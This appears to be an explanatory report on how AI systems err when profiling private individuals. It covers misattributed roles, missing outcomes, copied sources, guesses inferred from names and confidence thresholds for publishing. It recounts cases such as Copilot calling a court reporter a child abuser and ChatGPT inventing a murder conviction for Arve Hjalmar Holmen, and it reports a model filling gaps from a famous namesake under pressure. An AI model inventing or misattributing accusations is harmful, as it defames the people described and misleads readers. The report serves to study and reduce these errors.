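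A search engine can also rank newer pages higher, but it then loses some good ones. In Ouyang and colleagues' test, favoring newer pages cut the share of questions with an outdated document among the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the share with a document containing the current answer from 87% to 70%. If only four pages mention Berg, a page that drops out may be the only source for her qualifications.

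The profile must also present the change properly. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, recommend that an answer give the newest information first and, if useful, mention older information as outdated. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded as recommended to 74% of their questions that involved outdated or false sources. When models failed on outdated sources, they often hedged or listed several possible answers. A profile stating that Berg works at Northside or, according to other sources, at another clinic would make an ordinary job change look like a dispute.

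### A dismissal 15 years ago

Some old facts never become false. Suppose Berg's first employer dismissed her in 2011, and a local newspaper reported it accurately. The claim "Eastgate Clinic dismissed Berg in 2011" is still correct in 2026. Adding it to her draft profile would raise factual precision from 70% (seven of ten claims) to 73% (eight of eleven).

Accuracy still limits how a profile can use the report. If the profile omits the year, readers will probably assume the dismissal is recent. If a tribunal later ruled the dismissal unfair, a true sentence about it is misleading without the ruling. "Berg has a history of dismissals" is false, since there was only one.

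Relevance is a separate question, and it depends on who is reading and why. If Berg lost the job for injuring a patient, someone choosing a physiotherapist has a reason to know, even after 15 years, although a professional regulator's record would be a better guide to whether she is safe now. If she lost it for arriving late, the report is of almost no use to a patient, and it is of no use to an old school friend in either case.

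The argument for including the dismissal is that readers who have the date can judge its importance themselves. That argument works better for a minister, whose profile might contain a hundred other facts about later work. Newspapers report dismissals more readily than uneventful years of good practice, so a profile of Berg built from the web might devote one sentence in ten to a single event from the start of her career. Such a profile would give readers a distorted picture of her even though every sentence in it was true.

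A system therefore needs to record accuracy and relevance separately. If it labels the dismissal "outdated", like the Northside job, an editor may try to correct an accurate sentence, or keep it because it passed the fact check. The distinction also matters to Berg, who can object to the Northside claim because it is false but would have to object to the dismissal based on its age and the harm it does, which some privacy laws recognise as grounds for erasure.

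## Events assigned to the wrong person or the wrong role

Anna Berg's draft profile blames her for a bus accident she only witnessed. The news report is about the right Anna Berg, so a system could make this mistake even if it told her apart from every namesake and dated every page correctly.

A misattributed event is a real event that a profile assigns to the wrong person, or to the right person in the wrong role. Profiles can also report how an event began but not how it ended, or describe an event that never took place. The examples in the table add an arrest and an injured patient to Berg's story.

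| Error | The facts | The profile's version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | A namesake committed fraud | Berg has a fraud conviction |
| Wrong role | Berg saw a bus accident | Berg caused a bus accident |
| Missing end | Police arrested Berg for theft, and a court acquitted her | Police arrested Berg for theft |
| Invented event | Nothing of the kind happened | Berg injured a patient |

Each error takes different evidence to catch. Identifying details, such as an occupation, show that the conviction belongs to a namesake. A close reading of the accident report is enough to correct Berg's role. An acquittal a year after an arrest won't appear in a report of the arrest, so finding it takes another search. An invented event has no source, and the best evidence against it is often the absence of reports when there should be many.

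Nobody knows how common these errors are. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, searched three databases of AI incidents and a set of privacy complaints for false statements about people. They found very few documented cases, many of which came to light because someone complained. They sort the errors into eight kinds, including wrong identity, wrong role and invented fact, and note that one answer can contain several. For example, a model falsely described Clyde Vanel, a New York state legislator, as accused of sexual harassment and stripped of his committee posts. Vanel had called for another politician to resign over harassment, and the model invented the loss of his committee posts.

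An AI system may assign an event to someone who does not exist. According to the AI Incident Database's *General public of Australia*, one system reportedly credited a fictional person with intervening in an attack, when the real bystander was Ahmed Al Ahmed, who was injured.

### How a bystander becomes an offender

A crime report may name the offender, victim, witnesses, police officers, lawyers, judge and journalist. A language model writing without a source text relies on which words tend to occur together, and all these names appear near the description of the crime.

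This may explain a false answer about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. According to UTS (2024), an Australian university, ChatGPT apparently described him as "involved in the payment of bribes" in the Securency scandal. He was actually the whistleblower. A whistleblower's name may appear in more articles about a scandal than the names of the people who paid the bribes. Similar mistakes happen outside crime. In one of Magnussen and Böhme's examples, a model falsely stated that Celina Euchner is married to the rapper Kontra K, whom she had interviewed.

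A system that reads web pages can assign someone the wrong role even when the source page gives the correct one. Suppose a report on an accident reads: "The bus mounted the pavement outside the station. Anna Berg, a physiotherapist, gave police a statement. Officers are investigating the driver." If the system keeps only the first two sentences, Berg is the only person left in the excerpt. A model that tries to explain the crash in her biography may then describe her as the driver.

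### Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau spent decades covering trials in Tübingen, Germany. In August 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it presented his articles. Heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot falsely described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. It had attributed to him the acts of defendants in cases he had covered. Copilot also gave out his real address and phone number. When he asked a further question, it said it was "unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past has a family", although he has no known criminal past.

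Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes the false answers to the model's training text. If a journalist covers 200 trials, each defendant's name may appear in only a few articles about crime, while the journalist's name appears in the coverage of all 200. That would explain why a model associates the journalist's name with crime in general.

It explains the details less well. Copilot falsely described Bernklau as a 54-year-old defendant who had confessed in court and was remorseful, details that sound like they came from one particular trial report. Copilot could use Bing search results, as a guest pointed out in a German television report on alugha, a video translation platform. It may therefore have fetched one of Bernklau's articles and treated his byline as the name of the accused. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, so the journalist's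 name can be the only full name on the page.

Nieman Lab suggests that a permanent fix would require removing Bernklau's name from his articles in the training data, but that would not help if Copilot misread a page it had just fetched. In that case, software could mark the byline as the author's name before the model reads the article. As heise online notes, lawyers and judges face a similar risk. Their names are harder to label automatically because they appear in the body of a report.

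The false answers disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but Copilot gave them again about three days later. When the television reporters asked for comment, the company cited its terms of use, which exclude liability for Copilot's answers. Nieman Lab reported that by September 22, 2024, Microsoft had written an automatic reply to questions about the case, which explained the error and stated that Bernklau was not guilty. Magnussen and Böhme instead describe a filter that stopped Copilot from using his name at all. The two accounts may refer to different dates or versions of the product.

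Bernklau also filed a criminal complaint. The authorities rejected it because no real person could be considered the author of the answers. Ibrahim (2026) uses the case in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* to illustrate how hard it is to hold anyone accountable.

### An arrest without its outcome

Suppose police arrested Berg for theft and a court acquitted her a year later. The claim "Police arrested Berg for theft" will always be true, but "Berg is awaiting trial" became stale on the day of the verdict.

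A system can easily find a person's arrest and miss their acquittal. Newspapers may report an arrest prominently and give the verdict a short paragraph, or nothing. If eight pages cover the arrest and one covers the acquittal, a system that opens four of the nine at random will miss the acquittal 56% of the time. A real search may do worse, because it ranks pages by how well they match the query, and the page about the verdict may identify the person only as "a physiotherapist". Even if the system finds both pages, the model may leave out the acquittal when it summarizes them.

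The omission barely affects the usual measures. Factual precision doesn't change, because the arrest is a correct claim, and recall falls by only one fact.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private individual from Trondheim, Norway, with three sons. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving the maximum sentence of 21 years. It also gave a false date and place for the deaths and described national media coverage that did not exist.

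The answer nevertheless contained real details. According to noyb (2025), the Austrian privacy organisation that represents Holmen, it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap between the two boys in the answer was close to that between his own sons. It is unclear how ChatGPT produced these details. They may have been in its training text, or some may have been lucky guesses.

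The form of the question may have contributed to the false story. Most people with a biography online have done something that attracted attention, so a model trained on such texts will tend to give a reason for fame. ChatGPT's answer introduced Holmen as someone who "gained attention due to a tragic event" and then described an event that never happened.

A neighbour who knows that Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons may find the false story more convincing because it gets those details right. A search would have been a better test, because a double murder that shocked a country would have left hundreds of articles. Finding none is strong evidence that it never happened. This reasoning fails for minor events. If a profile contains a false claim that a patient once complained about Berg, finding no report of a complaint proves very little, because nobody would have published one.

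Searching also becomes less reliable once an invented story is known. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely named the law professor Jonathan Turley as the accused in a sexual harassment scandal, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley wrote an opinion piece about it, and Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* recounts that Bing then repeated the false accusation and cited his piece as proof. A checker that looks only for pages containing both Holmen's name and the word "murder" would now find many news reports from around the world, all about a murder that never happened.

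On March 20, 2025, noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. The complaint alleges a breach of Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data. The article requires those who process personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Holmen had already written to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

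In the complaint, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to restrict the processing of Holmen's data in the meantime. It also suggested a fine. It acknowledged that ChatGPT had since gained web search, which might make a repeat less likely, but the original conversation still existed.

The organisation noyb had argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI made the relevant decisions in the United States and its Dublin office mainly did sales work, but the Irish Data Protection Commission has become the lead authority. On its case page, noyb lists the complaint as pending one year and eight months after filing, and the most recent entry dates from June 30, 2025.

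### True statements in a false order

A text can also mislead readers about what happened even when every statement in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike was violent, the two broke up, and Amy later went out with John. If a writer mentions the outing before the violence, readers will conclude that Amy provoked the violence.

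MontageLie is a test built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, and software shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, instructed to present each event as happening after the previous one. The test has four levels of difficulty, ranging from the easiest, with 80 to 90% of event pairs in the wrong order, to the hardest, with only 5 to 15%. In a sample of 200 shuffled texts, human annotators judged that at least 96% at every level had a different meaning from the original.

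The team then tested how well automatic checkers could tell the correct summaries from the shuffled ones. A checker that always rates the correct text higher scores 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Checker | How it reads the text | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | Sentence by sentence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
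| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Claim by claim | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No existing checker averaged above 0.65, and FActScore did no better than guessing. The correct and shuffled versions of a summary produce nearly the same list of claims, and FActScore judges each claim alone, so it gives both versions nearly the same score. A stronger model would not solve this, because the order is lost before the model judges any claim. A checker that reads the whole text still has the order, and current models would probably do better at this than the older ones in the test.

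Zheng and colleagues also built a checker that looks at order, DoveScore. It separates events from descriptions, such as "Berg is a physiotherapist", which have no place in a sequence. It checks each claim against the source and then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source:

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events)

DoveScore = e × (share of events correct × order score) + (1 − e) × share of descriptions correct

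Here, e is the share of claims that are events. DoveScore averaged 0.65, well above FActScore but only slightly above GPT-4o-mini when given the whole text.

Suppose Berg resigned from Northside in March 2023, and a patient complained about the clinic's billing in May. A profile reads, "In 2023 a patient complained about Northside Clinic. Berg then resigned." The word "then" is false, but a system that splits the text into "a patient complained in 2023" and "Berg resigned in 2023" will find both claims correct. With only these two events, the order score is zero, so DoveScore reveals the error. But a profile with ten events has 45 pairs, and reversing this one lowers the order score only to 98%, so the score, like average precision, can stay high despite a single error that does most of the harm.

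MontageLie's stories are fictional and deliberately misleading, so the test does not measure how often a profile gets events out of order by accident. A system that works from undated pages does run that risk. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) argues that true sources can also mislead a model, based on tests with truthful fragments that suggest a false conclusion.

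### Who did what to whom, and what happened later

For Berg's accident claim, a checker needs to compare roles as well as names. It should read the full report and record who acted, what they did, whom it affected, and why anyone else appears in the story:

| Question | The news report | The draft profile |
|---|---|---|
| Who was driving? | An unnamed bus driver | Not stated |
| What did Berg do? | Saw the accident and gave police a statement | Caused the accident |
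| Who is under investigation? | The driver | Not stated |

The second row shows the error. Changing the claim to "Berg witnessed a bus accident" makes it correct and raises the draft's factual precision from 70% to 80%.

The check works only if the claim specifies what the person did. "Berg was involved in a bus accident" could describe a driver, a victim or, loosely, a witness, so a lenient checker may accept it. The false description of Hood as "involved in the payment of bribes" is equally vague, and phrases such as "linked to" and "in connection with" cause similar problems. A checker should replace such phrases with a specific verb from the source, or record the role as unknown if the source has none.

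The checker should then look for later reports, because the first report of an accident or arrest is often the least complete. An inquiry might find that the brakes failed, in which case a profile that blamed the driver would be wrong even if it identified the right person. Since later reports may leave out names, the search should also use the place, the date and the type of event. For a criminal case, the record should have a field for the outcome, with separate entries for a conviction, an acquittal, dropped charges and no outcome found. If the field is empty, a model may write as though the case were still open or the arrest had led to a conviction.

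### What a true sentence can imply

The sentence "Police questioned Anna Berg after a bus accident" is true if officers took her statement as a witness, but many readers will still suspect her. People expect a short biography to mention only what matters about its subject, and a routine witness interview seems too trivial to include, so they look for a more serious meaning. Adding "as a witness" removes most of the suspicion.

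A denial can also create suspicion. Microsoft's automatic reply correctly stated that Bernklau was not guilty, but it also linked his name to child abuse for people who might never have seen the accusations. Holmen worried about readers who believe "there is no smoke without fire", according to a news report reposted on Youboox. A profile stating that Berg "has never been convicted of fraud" would be true but would still make a patient wonder why anyone had raised the question.

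Checking only the stated claims misses a false implication, because the profile never states it. An evaluator can detect it by showing the profile to people who have not seen the sources and asking what they think Berg did. If most say she caused the accident, the evaluator can add that as a claim and mark it false. A profile with ten correct claims and one false implication would then score 91% instead of 100%.

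Readers sometimes disagree about what a sentence implies, so the evaluator should ask several people and report how many drew the false conclusion. The question has to be open, because asking "Did Berg cause the accident?" would suggest that conclusion to them.

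## What counts as evidence about a person

A page is evidence for a claim about Anna Berg if it would probably read differently had the claim been false. Northside Clinic's old staff page is evidence that she once worked there, because clinics rarely list people they never employed. A guess about her job based on her name is not evidence, however convincing it looks, because she would have the same name whatever her job. Ten websites that copy a report also add no evidence, because the copies would read the same whether the original was right or wrong.

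### What a name suggests

Language models can give correct answers about people who probably don't appear in their training data. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) used models to infer the race of voters in Florida and North Carolina from their names. At best, the answers matched the voters' self-reported race 84.7% of the time. A correct answer about a private individual is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about that person.

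Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested what a model produces about ordinary people. They first surveyed 155 EU residents, 60% of whom wanted a tool to show them what a model associates with their name. Another 303 residents, from 19 EU countries, then used such a tool to question GPT-4o, now an old model, without web search.

Each participant entered a full name, chose three features from a list of 50, and typed in the true answers. The tool sent GPT-4o sentences that ended with the first two letters of a word, such as "Anna Berg's occupation is ph", and asked it to complete the word. One pair of letters came from the true answer and 20 others were random. The tool tried several wordings, ranked the completions by how often they appeared and the probability GPT-4o assigned them, and showed the participant the top ones. The participant then marked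 whether the first was right.

Participants judged 45% of the top answers correct. The table first lists the eleven features that reached at least 60%, then four that did much worse.

| Feature | Correct | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 105 |
| Number of people killed | 88% | 8 |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 61 |
| Native language | 77% | 56 |
| Eye colour | 72% | 54 |
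| Hair colour | 72% | 43 |
| Facial hair | 71% | 14 |
| Awards received | 67% | 3 |
| Languages spoken | 63% | 30 |
| Country of citizenship | 62% | 28 |
| Place of education | 60% | 10 |
| Employer | 14% | 7 |
| Occupation | 7% | 30 |
| Date of birth | 4% | 44 |
| Height | 0% | 47 |

Few of the eleven attributes require any knowledge of the person to guess correctly. A first name usually reveals someone's sex, and a surname often suggests a language and a country, which make some hair and eye colours more likely. "Heterosexual" is right for most people, and nearly everyone has killed zero people. Also, the results for killings come from only eight people, and those for awards from only three.

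A date of birth is a better test of knowledge, because a guess at a full date is almost never right. At least 83% of the birth dates GPT-4o gave for 100 famous people were correct, but it got two right for the ordinary participants.

GPT-4o's answers were correct 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it did not. Accuracy was 45.6% for rare names and 50.0% for common ones. If GPT-4o had been recalling facts about individuals, it should have done better with rare names, which fewer people share.

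Staufer and Morehouse see signs that some of the answers came from memory. Accuracy was 60.8% for details that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. But many of the online details, such as sex and languages, were easy to guess. Of the 30 people who asked about their occupation, 25 had it online, and GPT-4o got only two right. The method handles multi-word job titles badly, which may explain part of this.

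They also point out that GPT-4o did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes, which it could not have done by always answering "brown". The two-letter hint may explain this, because "bl" suggests "blue" whatever the person's name. The tool partly corrects for this by comparing each answer with the answer for an unnamed person. A system writing a real profile gets no such hint, so its guesses could be worse.

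Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues acknowledge in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (2026) that one cannot tell from the output alone whether a model's answer came from a memorised record, an inference from a cue or the most common value. For private individuals, a memorised record is the least likely source. Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people in *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) and found that the models had memorised more about people with a larger web presence.

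Correct guesses also inflate a profile's factual precision. Suppose a system guesses Berg's sex, native language and citizenship from her name and adds them to her draft, and all three are right. Factual precision rises from 70% (seven of ten claims) to 77% (ten of thirteen), although the system has no new evidence about her.

### Gaps filled from memory

A model can also add remembered facts to a text that lacks them. Wang and Song (2026) tested this in *When the Text Is Silent* with the names of 995 people whose Wikipedia articles are among the most read. They put each name into short invented texts about an ordinary person, then swapped in up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and one that was unrelated. Three models had to label the person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only what the text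 stated or clearly implied. If the text gave no answer, the correct label was "cannot determine".

Some texts contradicted information from the models' training, for instance by describing someone with a celebrity's name as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna never replaced such details with the celebrity's.

When other texts left the details out, Claude and Gemini still declined to give an occupation, age or country. Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did with an unrelated name, their age group 14.9 points more often, and their country 6.8 points more often. For example, when one text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden, Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment.

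Of Luna's 359 unsupported labels, 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so a checker using an encyclopedia would accept nearly all of them, even though the texts described ordinary people. In a profile of a private individual called Sheryl Crow, such a label would describe her famous namesake.

Pressure to answer made this worse. The gap for occupation grew by 8.7 points when the instructions included a warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed, and by 12.4 points when they included a bonus for every specific answer. An instruction to leave no gaps in a career, like the one in the *PolitNuggets* prompt, might well have a similar effect.

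Two changes reduced the gap to zero. The first was adding a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure, but this also lowered Luna's accuracy at reading gender from pronouns, from 85.9% to 77.7%. The second was replacing the name with a placeholder, which raised that accuracy to 100%. A profile system has to use the name to search and to decide whom a page is about, but it can hide the name when a model later extracts claims from the page.

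Most private individuals don't share a name with a celebrity, and the models should have no information about them. But when Wang and Song showed the models names alone, Luna claimed to recognise 14.5% of the unrelated control names and Gemini 19.9%, although the researchers had screened out notable people. Luna also assigned a gender in about a third of the texts where the name was the only clue to it.

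### Ten pages, one source

Suppose two sources are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10), and they make the same mistake at most that often. If the second copies the first, both are wrong whenever the first is, which is 10% of the time, and adding eight more copies does not lower that rate.

Usually nobody knows for certain whether one page copied another. If each page has a 10% chance of being wrong and there is a 20% chance that one copied the other, the chance that both are wrong is 2.8% (0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1%), nearly three times the 1% for independent pages. If the chance of copying is 50%, the chance that both are wrong is 5.5%.

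Sources can be independent on one question and not on another. If ten reporters attended a fraud trial, their reports are strong evidence that the court convicted a woman called Anna Berg. But none of them had any reason to check whether she was the physiotherapist from Northside, so ten reports are no better evidence of that than one.

Repeating a claim can make language models favour it, even when the repetition adds no new source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about an invented person, place or product. The models generally favoured a table credited to a government agency over one credited to a newspaper, and favoured both over one credited to a private person or a social media user. But when the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, crediting the same user both times, all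 13 models favoured it over the agency's.

When the researchers instead credited a single copy of the table to two different users, the models kept to the agency's version. They had responded to repeated text more than to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. The models were older and had to answer without reasoning first, so current systems may do better. Grouping copies before a model reads them is still safer.

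Some copies are easy to spot because they share whole sentences, a photograph or an unusual order of facts, or credit the same news agency. Sites with the same owner, including some people-search sites, often publish the same record. Different wording is little proof that two sources are independent, since software can rewrite an article in seconds.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts are. Two good independent sources will agree on most things because both are right. Suppose each source is wrong about Berg's start date 10% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong dates. Independent sources would give the same wrong date only 0.1% of the time, while a source and its copy would do so 10% of the time. So if two pages give the same wrong date, copying is by far the more likely explanation.

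To count sources properly, a system has to trace each claim back to whoever first recorded it. Two newspapers that rewrote the same police statement count as one source, but they would count as two if they had interviewed different witnesses. If the system cannot find where a claim began, it should treat all the pages that repeat it as a single source.

Generated profiles make evidence about a person harder to judge, because one system's output can become another's source. Suppose a system wrongly describes Berg as a clinic manager, a directory copies the profile, and a second system finds the directory. The second system can now cite the directory for a claim the first system made up. If the first system later updates its profile, it may also find the directory and treat its own mistake as confirmed.

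The second system may also be predisposed to accept the mistake. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials with 12 models, mostly on mathematical, logical and scientific problems. The models accepted a wrong answer from outside more readily if they had already leaned towards it. If this holds for biographies too, a model will often accept a false job that a similar model found plausible.

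### Nicolas Kayser-Bril

On 23 August 2025, Nicolas Kayser-Bril searched for his own name and found a profile of himself on a site he had never heard of, ArchZine, which belonged to a small Bulgarian company. Kayser-Bril is a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, and he describes the discovery in *An AI slop farm stole my identity* (2025). The profile had his photograph, an accurate biography, a link to his Instagram account and an email address at the site. Below it were articles he had never written, ranging from invented news to horoscopes, all apparently generated by software.

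Google News picked up the articles. They then appeared on his page at Muck Rack, a service that automatically collects journalists' work, and ChatGPT began describing him as working for ArchZine. A checker might have counted ArchZine, Google News and Muck Rack as three sources, but the last two only repeated false information from the first.

The correct biography made the false articles more believable. A system that compared the profile with known details about Kayser-Bril would have found a match and rightly concluded that the page was about him. It would also have needed to check who had written the page. The link to his Instagram account didn't show that he had, because anyone can link to anyone's account. A link to ArchZine from his own account or from AlgorithmWatch would have been real evidence. The email address was a small warning sign, since it misspelled his first name as "nikolas".

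Bing removed the articles from its results when he asked. Google refused, saying that the page was obviously related to his current job and that he would have to prove he did not work there. That is hard for anyone to prove, because there is rarely a record of where a person does not work. ArchZine, which made the claim, could have shown a contract if one existed.

Lawyers in Paris then wrote to ArchZine's French office, and the site promptly put another name on the profile, this time a lawyer's. Kayser-Bril paid legal fees equal to about two weeks' work at the minimum wage. He also found nine other people whose identities the site had taken, including a chef and a hairdresser. Many of the fake profiles were still online two months later.

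### What each kind of source can establish

The models in Schuster and colleagues' test ranked sources by type, with government first. This ranking is a reasonable default, but the best source depends on the claim.

| Source | Good evidence for | Weak evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Official register | A licence, a company directorship, a court judgment | Daily work, or which namesake an entry means if it gives only a name |
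| Employer's page | A person's role there when the page was written | Whether the person still works there, or how good the work is |
| News report | What happened, when, and who had which role | Private details, and anything that happened later |
| Self-written profile | Interests, preferred name, the outline of a career | Awards, seniority, the person's part in a dispute |
| Posts by others | That someone made a claim, or that a person attended an event | Whether the claim is true |
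| People-search site | Leads, such as a former address or surname | Almost anything on its own |

A professional register is the best source for Berg's qualification, because the body that keeps it has checked her documents. Her own recent post may be a better source for her current job, since the register might still list the employer she had when she last renewed. A police or court record is better evidence of her part in the accident than a news report, and a news report that quotes the police is better than a neighbour's post.

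People-search sites rank last as evidence for nearly every claim. They collect records from elsewhere, so at best they repeat a source that a system could consult directly. They also mix people up, as the customers in He and colleagues' study found. An old surname from such a site can still be a useful search term.

People describe themselves most reliably when they know the facts well and gain nothing by misstating them. If Berg writes that she left Northside in 2023, few people are better placed to know, and she has little reason to lie. If she adds that she was the clinic's most popular physiotherapist, she may not know and has a reason to exaggerate. A system should judge the two claims separately, even if they appear in one sentence.

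Attribution helps with claims that people make about themselves. "Berg describes herself as a specialist in sports injuries" is true if she does, whether or not she has the training. But the wording is misleading unless readers can see that nobody has checked the claim, and unless Berg wrote the page herself. Kayser-Bril's profile on ArchZine looked self-written, but he had no part in it.

### If a guess is right 90% of the time

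There is a serious case for publishing good guesses. The agents that profiled politicians had a precision of about 0.90, and political scientists find such records useful. If a sourced claim with a one-in-ten chance of error is good enough to publish, a guess with the same chance seems no worse. It may even be more reliable than some sources, such as an old staff page cited for someone's current employer. Guesses also fill gaps that make a profile awkward to write, such as not knowing which pronoun to use.

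The accuracy of guesses based on names depends on which people are counted. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. It labelled only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. A conventional program, when restricted to the half it was most confident about, was correct 94.1% of the time. In a second test, on the gender of people with Chinese names written in Latin letters, every tool's accuracy on the most ambiguous names was between 50.9% and 52.0%, barely better than chance.

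The errors are also concentrated among particular people. Pipal and colleagues cite an earlier survey of scholars in which the most accurate gender tool misclassified 43% of the Chinese women. If one system misclassifies a woman because of her name, others probably will too, so the same false claim appears in profile after profile and the agreement between systems looks like confirmation.

An overall accuracy of 90% can hide very poor accuracy on the claims that matter most. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a fraud conviction, and a system guessing who they are correctly classifies 90% of those with a conviction and 90% of those without. It flags nine of the 10 who have a conviction, but also 99 of the 990 who don't, so 99 of its 108 accusations (92%) are false.

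The strongest reason to treat sources and guesses differently is that further reading can correct a source. A newer page can contradict the old staff page about Berg, and she can point to the date. A guess based on her name has no date or author, and she can answer it only with her own word. Once the guess is published, another system may also cite it as a source.

Guesses about individuals can be useful in research on large groups, where individual errors matter less if the method allows for them. But in Pipal and colleagues' sample, treating each guess as a fact understated the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration by 36% to 65%. A method that used probabilities came within about one percentage point of the true gap of 53 points. A profile describes only one person, so errors can't balance out across a group.

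A guess about a single person is more useful for finding evidence than as a claim in a profile. If Berg's name suggests that she is Swedish, a system can search in Swedish and may find a register entry or an interview that settles the question. If it finds nothing, writing "probably Swedish" gives readers no more than they could have guessed from her name. Pages about her will usually show which pronoun to use, and if they don't, the profile can repeat her name.

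## Deciding what may be published

After weighing the evidence for a claim, a publisher can print the claim, soften it, add a date to it, send it to a person for checking, or leave it out. The publisher can also withhold the whole profile. Abstention means leaving out a claim or withholding a profile because the evidence is too weak. The table applies each choice to Anna Berg.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
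|---|---|---|
| Publish | The evidence is strong for the harm an error would do | A professional register gives the year Berg qualified |
| Soften or date | The evidence supports a weaker claim | "Northside's website listed Berg as a physiotherapist in 2021" |
| Send to a person | The claim matters and someone could settle it | An editor reads the accident report and finds that Berg was a witness |
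| Drop | Nobody can settle it, or it isn't worth the risk | The court report gives only a name and an age |
| Publish no profile | Nobody can tell which pages are about the subject | Every page gives only Berg's name and a town where two Anna Bergs live |

### How certain a claim should be

A false conviction does far more harm than a wrong job title, so a publisher should demand stronger evidence for it. A simple calculation shows how much stronger. Let p be the chance that a claim is correct, B the benefit of publishing it if it is correct, and H the harm of publishing it if it is false. Publishing does more good than harm on average if:

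p × B > (1 − p) × H

This is the same as requiring p to be greater than H ÷ (B + H).

Suppose we give 1 point for a correct claim about a job title or a fraud conviction. We subtract 4 points for a wrong job title, because a patient may go to the wrong clinic, and 999 for a false claim of a fraud conviction, because Berg may lose her job and her patients.

| Claim | Harm if false | Certainty needed | Average result at 95% certainty |
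|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | 4 | 80% | 0.75 points gained |
| Fraud conviction | 999 | 99.9% | 49 points lost |

A page that matched Berg's name, town and age had a 95% chance of being about her. That probability is high enough to publish a job title from the page, but far too low to publish a criminal conviction.

The points are judgments, and people will disagree about them. A family hiring a carer may value a true report of a conviction much more than a job title. If that report is worth 20 points, the certainty needed falls to 98%, which the court report still doesn't reach. The benefit also goes to readers and the harm to Berg, so a publisher that counts only its own gains and losses will require too little certainty.

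*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes similar arithmetic for testing models. The test would state how confident a model should be before answering and set the penalty for wrong answers accordingly, deducting 1 point if the required confidence is 50% and 9 points if it is 90%. Ideally the penalty would reflect real harm, but according to the paper this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A publisher of profiles has a narrower task and can manage with a few penalty levels, such as one each for hobbies, jobs and accusations.

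If the instructions don't set a confidence threshold for answering, the model uses its own, which may be very low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports one test in which Gemma 27B was given no threshold and became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, that cutoff would make sense only if a wrong answer did less harm than a right answer did good. When the instructions included a threshold, the model was somewhat more cautious than they required.

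### Filtering by confidence

The simplest automatic filter scores each claim and drops those below a cut-off. To get scores, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, tried asking GPT-4 how confident it was in each claim. They also tried having it answer the same question five more times and counting how many answers contained the claim. Scores can also come from a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

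None of these scores accounts for namesakes. If the court report is among the pages, all five extra drafts may mention the conviction, and a support checker will mark it as supported. The score therefore has to include the chance that the page is about the subject. If a checker gives a 98% probability that the report describes a conviction, but there is only a 50% chance that the report is about the physiotherapist, the claim should score 49%.

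A score of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of such claims are right, and the same cut-off can affect models very differently. *APTInvestBench* (2026) removed every claim with a confidence below 0.9 from reports by AI agents that investigate cyberattacks. GPT-6-Astra's reports kept 99% of their original coverage of the evidence, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kept 46%. A publisher that switches models therefore needs to reset the cut-off using claims that people have checked.

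### Conformal filtering

Conformal filtering chooses the cut-off so that a given share of profiles should come out with no false claims at all. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it from conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching guarantees to the output of any model. For profiles, it would work like this:

1. The system writes profiles of 99 people, splits them into claims and scores each claim.
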